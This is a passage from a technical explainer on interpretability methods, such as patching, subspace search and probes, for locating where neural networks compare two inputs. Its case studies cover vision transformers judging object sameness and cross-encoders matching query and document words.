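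In a larger network, the last layer at which patching b's tokens works shows when the necessary information has left them, but the comparison may come later. If layer 4 only copied b into a's tokens and layer 7 did the comparing, patching b would stop working at the same point as if layer 4 had done the comparing. The researcher therefore has to patch other positions too, especially the answer position.

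Patching every position in a layer at once cannot locate a comparison, because the patch would flip the answer at every layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing all the states of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided the two inputs have equal lengths and aligned tokens. Patching one position can move the answer only partway. In one film review they tested, two words carried the sentiment, and patching either one early in the network moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

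After an exchange, b's tokens may hold the result of a comparison as well as b's own features, and patching them would flip the answer for a different reason. Choosing the source pair carefully separates the two. Let s and t be two items, and let the base pair be (s, t), for which the correct answer is "different". The researcher replaces the state of the second item:

| Source pair | Answer if the state carries features | Answer if the state carries the result |
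|---|---|---|
| (t, s), "different" | "same" | "different" |
| (t, t), "same" | "different" | "same" |

For the base pair (s, t), if the source is (t, s), the copied state carries the features of s, which match the first item of the base pair, but any comparison result stored in it would be "different". If the source is (t, t), the features do not change, so only a stored result could flip the answer.

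Huang and Chang's counting model shows why both rows matter. In the early layers, copying the state of an object missing from the second image raised the count, as it should if the state carries the object's features. In the middle layers, even copying the state of an object already in both images raised the count.

### Finding the part of the state to exchange

A whole state holds many features, so exchanging an object's colour without changing its shape requires knowing which part of the state encodes colour. Distributed alignment search finds that part by training a rotation of the state. It replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with their values from the source run and adjusts the rotation until the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* to exchange the colours and shapes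 of objects in vision transformers that judge whether two objects match.

Because the search selects for a certain answer, it can find effects that the network does not normally produce. Suppose the answer depends on the first coordinate of a state minus the second, and the source state exceeds the base state by 3 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. Copying the whole state moves the answer by 3 − 2 = 1, but copying only the first coordinate moves it by 3. A search that favors larger effects will select only the first coordinate, although in normal runs the second always cancels most of its influence.

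Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole-state patching in six small language models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and place in the sentence that they tested. For one verb in a film review, whole-state patching moved the answer by 9 per cent of the full effect of switching the input, and the learned direction moved it by 86 per cent. At 4,300 combinations, the learned direction had an effect where whole-state patching showed no significant one, though most of these effects were small.

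Much of the excess came from attention. Patching along a learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the patched position than an ordinary change of input would. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed, 58 per cent of the total excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its total effect. Training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state, instead of to favour the new answer, also removed most of the excess.

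A researcher who exchanges a learned feature should also copy the whole state at the same place. If exchanging the feature has a larger effect than copying the whole state, the researcher should treat the larger effect as a product of the search that found the feature. If copying the whole state has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because two features in the state may have opposite effects that cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output. The net effect is enough to determine what this position contributes on these inputs, but the network could still be using one of the features.

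More flexible searches are worse at locating a comparison. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested them on a small three-layer network that received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether both pairs or neither contained equal vectors. A search using rotations could manipulate each pair's equality in the first two layers but much less well in the third, which seems to show where the network represents these equalities. A search using nonlinear maps succeeded almost perfectly at every layer, so its success did not indicate where the equalities were represented.

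The nonlinear search also reached over 80 per cent accuracy in a network with random weights, which had learned no comparison. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, including that the hidden states still identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. The map can then compute the comparison itself, just as a nonlinear probe can. The advice in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to repeat an analysis on an untrained copy of the network therefore applies to subspace searches as much as to probes.

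Restricting the search to rotations is a sensible default, but it assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this restriction in part by noting that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causally relevant variable nonlinearly. However, it also mentions small recurrent networks that use nonlinear codes, and most searches in large models have looked only for linear ones.

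### Test 5: changing the result

The last test changes the comparison's result, and it can follow a method used by Lepori and colleagues. Their images contain two pairs of objects, and the network's task is to determine whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the objects of one pair, which gave one direction for "same" and one for "different". They then added the "different" direction to the states of a matching pair and checked whether the network's output was what it would be if that pair didn't match. As a control, they added the "same" direction to a pair that already matched, which should leave the output unchanged. The intervention worked reliably at only one layer, though the probe stayed accurate at all later layers.

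Using two pairs makes this a strong test. Turning the first pair from "same" to "different" should change the final answer to "different" if the items in the second pair match, and to "same" if they don't. A direction that only pushed the output towards the word "different" would therefore fail on half the images. In a task with only one pair, the relation and the answer coincide, so the researcher has to separate them by reversing the answer words in half the prompts.

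The control rules out that any added vector of this kind flips the answer, but it is a mild test because it pushes the state further towards the class it already belongs to. Adding a random vector of equal length is a useful second control. The size of an edit also matters for interpreting null results. Khan and colleagues found no effect when they erased the direction of a probe for option names, but they caution that this edit was weaker than a random one, so the result is little evidence about whether the model uses the direction. The strengths that Ahmad and colleagues used suggest a reasonable range, from the value on a "same" pair to the value on a "different" pair. Beyond that point, the responses in their models levelled off.

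Tests 4 and 5 narrow down the comparison's location from opposite sides. In the toy network, b's features affect the answer up to layer 3, and the result can affect it only from layer 4 on, so the comparison takes place in layer 4. A real network may have layers where neither intervention works, perhaps because the features have moved to tokens the researcher did not patch. It may also have layers where both work, for instance if it compares colours before shapes.

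### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation of convergence predicts if nothing else happens before the readout. In every row but the last, whatever produces the answer compares the inputs at the very end.

| Explanation | Test 1: rise appears in | Test 2: a's states when b changes | Test 3: blocking attention between inputs | Test 4: exchanging b's features | Test 5: changing the result |
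|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | separate runs, even untrained | stay the same | no loss | flips the answer up to the readout | no result before the readout |
| Common offset, or averaging within one text | separate runs, sometimes untrained | stay the same | no loss | flips the answer up to the readout | no result before the readout |
| Mixing by attention | joint runs, even untrained | change | no more loss than from control blocks | works up to the readout, but more weakly after mixing | no result before the readout |
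| Training for a later readout | separate runs, trained only | stay the same | no loss | flips the answer up to the readout | no result before the readout |
| A probe that compares | separate runs (probe accuracy) | stay the same | no loss | flips the answer up to the readout | no result before the readout |
| A relation that the network computes but does not use | joint runs (probe accuracy) | change | no more loss than from control blocks | flips the answer up to the readout | no effect on the answer |
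| A comparison inside the network | possibly no extra rise | change if the inputs meet in a's tokens | loss if the block covers every needed route | works until later layers have read b | flips the answer until later layers have read the result |

Several rows can be true of the same network. For example, shared weights may raise the similarity curve through the early layers, while the network compares the inputs at a few tokens in later layers. Tests 3 to 5 would then detect the comparison, and test 1 would still show that the rise in similarity was unrelated to it.

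## Where comparisons have been located in trained networks

Researchers have applied versions of these tests to vision transformers that judge whether objects match and to cross-encoders that score a document against a search query. In the best-studied vision transformer, the results place the comparison near the middle of the network, to within a layer or two. In cross-encoders, matching happens across most of the network, but retraining can confine it to a few layers.

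### Two objects in one picture

Lepori and colleagues built their pictures from 16 shapes and 16 colours, which combine into 256 objects. In the simpler of their two tasks, a picture contains two objects on a white background, and the correct answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. They added random noise to the colours, so two red crosses never have identical pixels. Each object lies within four patches, so the network has four tokens for it.

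Their main model was CLIP's image encoder, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. After fine-tuning on 6,400 pictures, it was correct on 99.3 per cent of new ones. Without further training, it reached 93.9 per cent on realistic renderings of objects on a table. The other models they tested stayed near 50 per cent on these renderings.

Both objects are in one picture, so attention can carry information between them from the start. To find out when it does, Lepori and colleagues measured what share of the attention from an object's tokens goes to the same object, the other object and the background. Attention within an object peaked at layer 3. Attention to the other object grew steadily and peaked at layer 6, after which nearly all attention went to the background. They call the two halves of this process a perceptual stage and a relational stage.

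They also exchanged features between pictures, using the trained rotations described under test 4, because attention patterns don't show what the answer depends on. For example, if the base picture contains an orange object and a brown one of the same shape, the answer is "different". Replacing the orange with brown from another picture should change the answer to "same". The correct answer for the other picture was also "different", so only copying the colour, and not that picture's answer, could produce "same".

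These exchanges worked in the first few layers, for colour and shape separately. From layer 5 on, they did no better than chance. As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the source picture, and this didn't beat chance at any layer.

The answer therefore seems to stop depending on the colour and shape in an object's own tokens by about layer 5. Attention between the objects peaks slightly later, at layer 6, so the transfers that matter most may happen while this attention is still growing. Alternatively, the network may still use colour and shape at layer 5 in a form that the search could not isolate.

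In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues gave both objects the same invented colour vector and checked whether the answer changed to "same". The sum of two real colour vectors worked best, followed by the average of two. Vectors sampled one coordinate at a time from the range of real values had limited success, and purely random vectors had none. The comparison therefore works for some values that the network has never encountered, which rules out a memorised list of objects. The failure with random vectors is harder to interpret, because they may disturb the later layers in other ways.

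### One pair against another

The harder task is the one described under test 5, with four objects in two pairs. One pair is always in the top left corner and the other can be anywhere else. CLIP's encoder got 98.3 per cent of new pictures right. Several measurements point to the same part of the network:

| Measurement | Layer |
|---|---|
| Attention within an object peaks | 3 |
| Attention within a pair peaks | 5 |
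| Probe for "this pair matches" reaches its highest accuracy | about 5, and stays there |
| Adding the probe's direction reliably changes the answer | 5 |
| Exchanging colour or shape stops working | 5 |

Attention between the two pairs peaks next, as one would expect if the network first judges each pair and then compares the judgements.

After layer 5, the probe stays accurate, but adding its direction no longer reliably changes the answer. The later layers may already have used the judgement, so the remaining copy is unused. The judgement may also have moved to other tokens, in which case changing the object tokens comes too late.

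The control described under test 5 had little effect at any layer, and the successful direction was the same for all objects. So the network represents "same" at layer 5 in a way that doesn't depend on what the two objects look like.

The feature exchanges are weaker evidence in this task than in the simpler one. Changing one object can change the relation in its pair, which always changes the final answer. In about half of the training examples, the search could therefore have succeeded by copying a judgement about the relation instead of a colour. Lepori and colleagues point out that this would give the wrong answer in the other half, so it cannot explain success well above 50 per cent.

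They suggest that after layer 6 the network continues computing in background tokens, which some vision transformers use as storage. The attention measurements support this only indirectly. A token receives information from the tokens it attends to, so an object token that attends to the background receives information from it. Storing a result in the background would require background tokens to attend to object tokens.

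### High accuracy without separate stages

CLIP's encoder is the clearest case, but other vision transformers solve the same tasks with less orderly attention. They share the same general design but differ in pretraining. ImageNet models learn to label photographs, MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and DINO and DINOv2 learn from pictures without labels.

| Pretraining | Pictures in pretraining | Two-object task | Four-object task | Separate stages in attention |
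|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | yes |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | yes, less cleanly |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | loosely |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | no |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | no |
| none | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | no |

In MAE and DINO, attention within objects and attention between objects are mixed throughout the network. The ImageNet model has roughly two stages, but MAE beats it on both tasks. A network can therefore learn to compare objects well without first finishing its encoding of each one.

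Adding a probe's direction worked about as well for DINOv2 as for CLIP. It worked much less well for the ImageNet, DINO and MAE models, and Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models don't use one general direction for "same" and one for "different". The three models still solve most of the four-object pictures, so they must compute the relations in some other form, which the experiments don't locate.

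Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data determines whether separate stages develop. The table fits that idea, but the models also differ in how they were trained, and five pretrained models are too few to separate the two effects.

They also tried to create the stages by adding two goals when training from random weights on only 32 of the 256 objects. One goal rewarded keeping shape and colour in different coordinates at layer 3. The other rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5, then within pairs, then between pairs.

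On the two-object task, either goal alone raised test accuracy from 76.5 per cent to about 94 per cent. On the four-object task, accuracy stayed at 50.1 per cent with the attention goal alone and rose only to 54.4 per cent with the coordinate goal alone. With both goals, it reached 94.1 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 91.4 per cent in another. Removing the reward for attention within objects lowered the 91.4 per cent figure only to 87.7 per cent, while removing the reward for attention within pairs lowered it to chance. So learning to exchange information between the right objects seems to have been a large part of the difficulty.

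This is good evidence that encoding first and comparing later is an effective solution for a network with little training data, though MAE's results show that it isn't the only one. Lepori and colleagues add that their tasks are very simple compared with most questions about real pictures, and that they haven't identified the attention heads and units that carry out either stage.

### Matching words in a cross-encoder

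Relevance is a looser relation than equality. A document can be relevant to a query because it contains the same words, related words or an answer that uses neither. A cross-encoder may therefore make many small comparisons between words and combine them into one score. It reads a CLS token, the query, a separator, the document and another separator as one sequence, and computes the score from the final state of the CLS token.

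In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) traced how one extra match reaches the score in MiniLM, a cross-encoder with 12 layers. They added a single word to the document in each query-document pair. For example, they added either "Quebec", a word from the query, or "Toronto", which has a similar meaning, to the document "Quebec is a small city in Canada". They then used path patching, which measures what one component passes directly to another. It copies the output of one attention head from the run with the extra word into the run without it, lets only one chosen later component respond, and keeps everything else fixed.

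Tracing backwards from the score identified four heads in layer 10 that pass the effect of the extra word to CLS. In these heads, CLS attends to the query's tokens. One of the four attends most to the rarest query words, with a correlation of 0.878 between attention and rarity. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread information about the rarer words among the query tokens. The matching happens earlier, in heads such as head 9 of layer 4, where tokens attend strongly to copies of themselves and more weakly to similar words.

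Lu and colleagues compare this process to BM25, a classic search formula that counts how often the query's words occur in a document and gives rare words more weight. They built a linear approximation of the model's score from the same components. Vast and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between this approximation and the model's actual scores.

This comes close to meeting all three conditions for a comparison. The matching heads have access to both texts, they respond to words that match, and the path to the score shows that later layers use the result. But adding a word makes the document longer as well as changing the number of matches. The cleanest control would add the same word when the query doesn't contain it, which would supply the other half of a mixed difference.

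Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, explain how a single head can detect a match. Before attention scores become weights, a head computes each one by multiplying two token states with a fixed matrix A. They write the state of a query token as q + x and that of a document token as d + y, plus some remainder. Here q and d are what all query tokens and all document tokens have in common, and x and y are the content of the two words. Without the remainder, the attention score is

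(q + x)ᵀA(d + y) = qᵀAd + qᵀAy + xᵀAd + xᵀAy

The first term makes query tokens attend to the document whatever the words are. The last term depends on both words. Vast and colleagues assume that the two middle terms are negligible, but the argument doesn't need this. Each of them depends on only one of the words, so both drop out of the mixed difference:

D = (x − x')ᵀA(y − y')

When A is the identity matrix, this is the formula for a twin encoder's dot-product score. A matching head therefore scores pairs of single words inside the network the way a twin encoder's readout scores pairs of whole texts at the end.

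For D to reflect sameness, A has to give high scores to pairs of words with similar content. Vast and colleagues measured this by splitting A into pairs of directions, one for each side of the multiplication, and adding up how well the directions in each pair line up, weighted by the pair's strength. This sum equals the sum of A's diagonal entries. If the coordinates of x are independent with variance 1, it is also the average content score of a word with itself, while two unrelated words average 0. The heads whose attention looked like matching tended to have high values and to favour attention between the query and the document over attention within either.

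### Identical words first, related meanings later

In their 2026 study, Vast and colleagues looked for matching heads in three cross-encoders. For every head, they compared relevant passages with randomly chosen ones and measured how strongly query and document tokens attend to each other, how concentrated that attention is, and how much of it goes to identical tokens. The most distinctive heads were in these layers, counting from 0:

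| Model | Number of layers | Matching identical tokens | Matching different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 12 | 4, 7 | 9 |
| MonoBERT-base | 12 | 3, 4 | 8, 9 |
| MonoBERT-large | 24 | 11, 15 | 15, 17 |

In all three models, heads that match identical tokens tend to be in earlier layers than heads that match related ones. This makes sense because the network can recognise a repeated word from its token alone, but often needs the surrounding words to determine what a word means.

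Attention patterns alone could be misleading, so the study also ranked the heads by a gradient-based estimate of how much each contributes to scoring a relevant passage above an irrelevant one. For MiniLM, eight of the top ten, all in layers 1 to 7, are among the matching heads that Lu and colleagues identified by patching. Because two different methods identified these eight heads, the model probably uses them to match words.

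The two studies' findings on related meanings seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues found that the same heads carry the effects of "Quebec" and "Toronto", with almost identical importance, whereas Vast and colleagues found different heads for identical and related tokens. This may be because Lu and colleagues selected each related word for its similarity to the query word in the model's embedding layer, so the two words were already similar before any layer had processed their context. A head that matches tokens by similarity would respond to such a word much as it would to a copy. The later heads may be needed for words whose relation depends on context.

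Some heads in MiniLM show the opposite pattern, in which query and document attend to each other more when the passage is irrelevant. Vast and colleagues suspect that this model detects signs of a mismatch. They also found that its relevance score rose as they made CLS attend more to itself and less to the other tokens, but they tested this on only one query and one unrelated document. A head that detects mismatches would still compare the texts, since its output depends on the relation between them.

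### Does early exchange matter?

An older account separates encoding from comparison in these models too. According to Vast and colleagues, Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020) proposed in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* that the model first builds context within the query and within the document, without attention between them, and that the two interact only afterwards. Vast and colleagues disagree, because they found that important transfers within each text and between the two texts occur in the same early and middle layers.

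Evidence from blocking attention is less clear than this suggests. In their 2025 paper, Vast and colleagues blocked one kind of transfer at a time in MonoBERT without retraining it. They measured ranking quality on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets 0.48:

| Blocked transfer | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| none | 0.81 |
| from document to query | 0.80 |
| from query to document | 0.79 |
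| within the document | 0.67 |
| everything to CLS | 0.48 |

The paper presents these results as evidence for transfers from query to document and as a reason to doubt that transfers in the opposite direction are important. But neither loss is statistically significant, and the two differ by only 0.01. Each direction may be able to replace the other. Blocking both at once would test this.

The 2026 study blocks both directions together, but it also blocks all attention within the query and within the document. When Vast and colleagues did this in every layer, ranking quality on familiar kinds of data fell to chance. Some of that loss must come from the missing context, since blocking attention within the document was harmful by itself. On unfamiliar data, both MonoBERT models kept part of their performance under this block, probably because CLS can still attend to both texts directly and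 match them there.

These blocks also leak information. Vast and colleagues set attention weights to zero after the model had computed them from all the tokens, and they didn't rescale the rest, so the remaining weights still reflect the blocked tokens. For example, if CLS attends strongly to the document, it attends less to itself, and the size of that remaining weight carries information about the document. When they let CLS in MiniLM receive information only from itself, in every layer, the model kept about 80 per cent of its original ranking quality. Because of this leak, which they acknowledge, blocking an exchange can underestimate how much the model depends on it.

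### Keeping query and document apart

The retraining experiment in *MICE* avoids this leak because it blocks attention before the model computes the weights. It adds the masks cumulatively, first restricting the separators, then blocking attention from CLS to the document, then from the document to the query, and finally from the query to the document in the early layers. The table omits the separator-only step. "Familiar data" means the kind of search data the models trained on, and "unfamiliar data" means BEIR, a collection of other search tasks. Scores are out of 100.

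| Model | Restriction | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 12 layers | none | 63.8 | 44.7 |
| | CLS can't read the document | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| | also, the document can't read the query | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| | also, no exchange in the first 4 layers | 62.6 | 47.2 |
| Ettin-32M, 10 layers | none | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| | CLS can't read the document | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| | also, the document can't read the query | 60.1 | 46.7 |
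| | also, no exchange in the first 6 layers | 59.9 | 42.8 |

With all restrictions in place, both models lose a similarly small amount on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data MiniLM gains 2.5 points and Ettin loses 5.5.

MiniLM's gain appears as soon as CLS can no longer read the document, so it doesn't come from keeping the texts apart. The paper suggests that the unrestricted model picks up misleading patterns through CLS's access to the document. The final step, which removes all exchange in the early layers, lowers the score on unfamiliar data by 1.8 points in MiniLM and 3.9 in Ettin, but on familiar data by only 0.4 and 0.2 points.

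*MICE* also reports results for PreTTR, an older design that likewise keeps the texts apart in MiniLM's first four layers but then allows every kind of exchange between them. PreTTR scored 63.4 on familiar data and 49.2 on unfamiliar data. Early exchange may therefore matter less when information can pass freely between the texts in later layers.

If MiniLM encodes the two texts separately for five or more layers, its score on familiar data starts to fall. The paper suggests that too few layers may remain for the comparison, or that the separate encodings may have lost something the comparison needs. Results from its final architecture, in which the query draws on a fixed encoding of the document in a few upper layers, help to distinguish these explanations. With four separate layers and three upper ones, it scored 62.5, against 64.1 for an ordinary cross-encoder with the same training, so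 three layers are enough for most of the comparison.

With eight separate layers and three upper ones, the score was 61.1. Adding a head that receives a list of which query and document tokens are identical raised it to 62.4. MiniLM seems to lose information about exact words when it encodes a text alone through too many layers. The extra head barely improved Ettin's score, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

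With four separate layers, the query and CLS receive nothing from the document before the fifth layer, so any comparison must happen in the three upper layers or the final readout. The query tokens must also exchange information with each other in those upper layers, since removing that attention made ranking collapse. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the model gathers matches in the query's tokens before passing them to CLS.

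### What a model uses and what it can do without

The early matching heads are compatible with the success of *MICE* because a retrained model does not have to work like the original. Identical words are easy to match in the first layers, and nothing in training pushed that matching into later layers in the finished MiniLM model studied by Lu and colleagues and Vast and colleagues.

Retraining needn't change the model much. Of the eight matching heads identified as important in both studies of MiniLM, only three are in the first four layers. The other five are in layers 4 to 7, where the query can still attend to the document in the masked model. The residual connections also carry word identity some way up the network, so later heads can do the matching that the early ones no longer can.

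A direct test would be to block all exchange between query and document in the first four layers of the finished model, before the attention weights are computed and without retraining. If its ranking became much worse than the retrained model's, the finished model would depend on early matching that it could have been trained to do without. If its ranking stayed about the same, the finished model would not need early matching either.

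The cases also suggest why some networks encode their inputs before comparing them, while others do both at the same time. Each shape in Lepori and colleagues' pictures is spread over four tokens, so the network has to assemble the shape before comparing it. A word is in its own token from the start, so a cross-encoder can match it while other heads are still working out the context. Matching by meaning can happen only after more of that context is available.

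This can't be the whole explanation. Each patch of a coloured object already contains its colour, so CLIP's encoder could presumably compare colours earlier than it does. MAE and DINO mix the two kinds of attention on the same pictures. So what a network learned in pretraining must matter as well as the task.

### Locations that a curve would have missed

Lepori and colleagues located comparisons using attention patterns, feature exchanges and added directions. The cross-encoder results came from patching, masks, attention patterns and gradients. None of these locations was identified from a cosine similarity curve.

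The closest equivalent is a set of accuracy curves in the 2026 study by Vast and colleagues. At each layer, they looked for the directions that best separate relevant from irrelevant pairs and measured how accurately these directions classify the states. In MiniLM, accuracy rose with depth for CLS, the query tokens and the document tokens. Most of the important matching heads come before the last layers, which mainly collect the results, so using the highest accuracy to locate the comparison would place it too late.

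MonoBERT-base illustrates the opposite error. Vast and colleagues applied the model's final classifier to CLS after each layer and found that the classifier's output was already close to the final prediction from about layer 3. Yet blocking everything that CLS receives from other tokens until the last few layers had little effect on the ranking. The early information about relevance in CLS wasn't necessary, because CLS could receive the same information later.

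Similarity might rise before a comparison begins. Lepori and colleagues infer from a few attention patterns that the four tokens of an object become more similar towards the end of the perceptual stage, as each attends to the other three. They didn't measure this similarity. If they are right, the similarity between one object's tokens would rise as the network finishes encoding that object, shortly before the two objects' tokens attend to each other most strongly.
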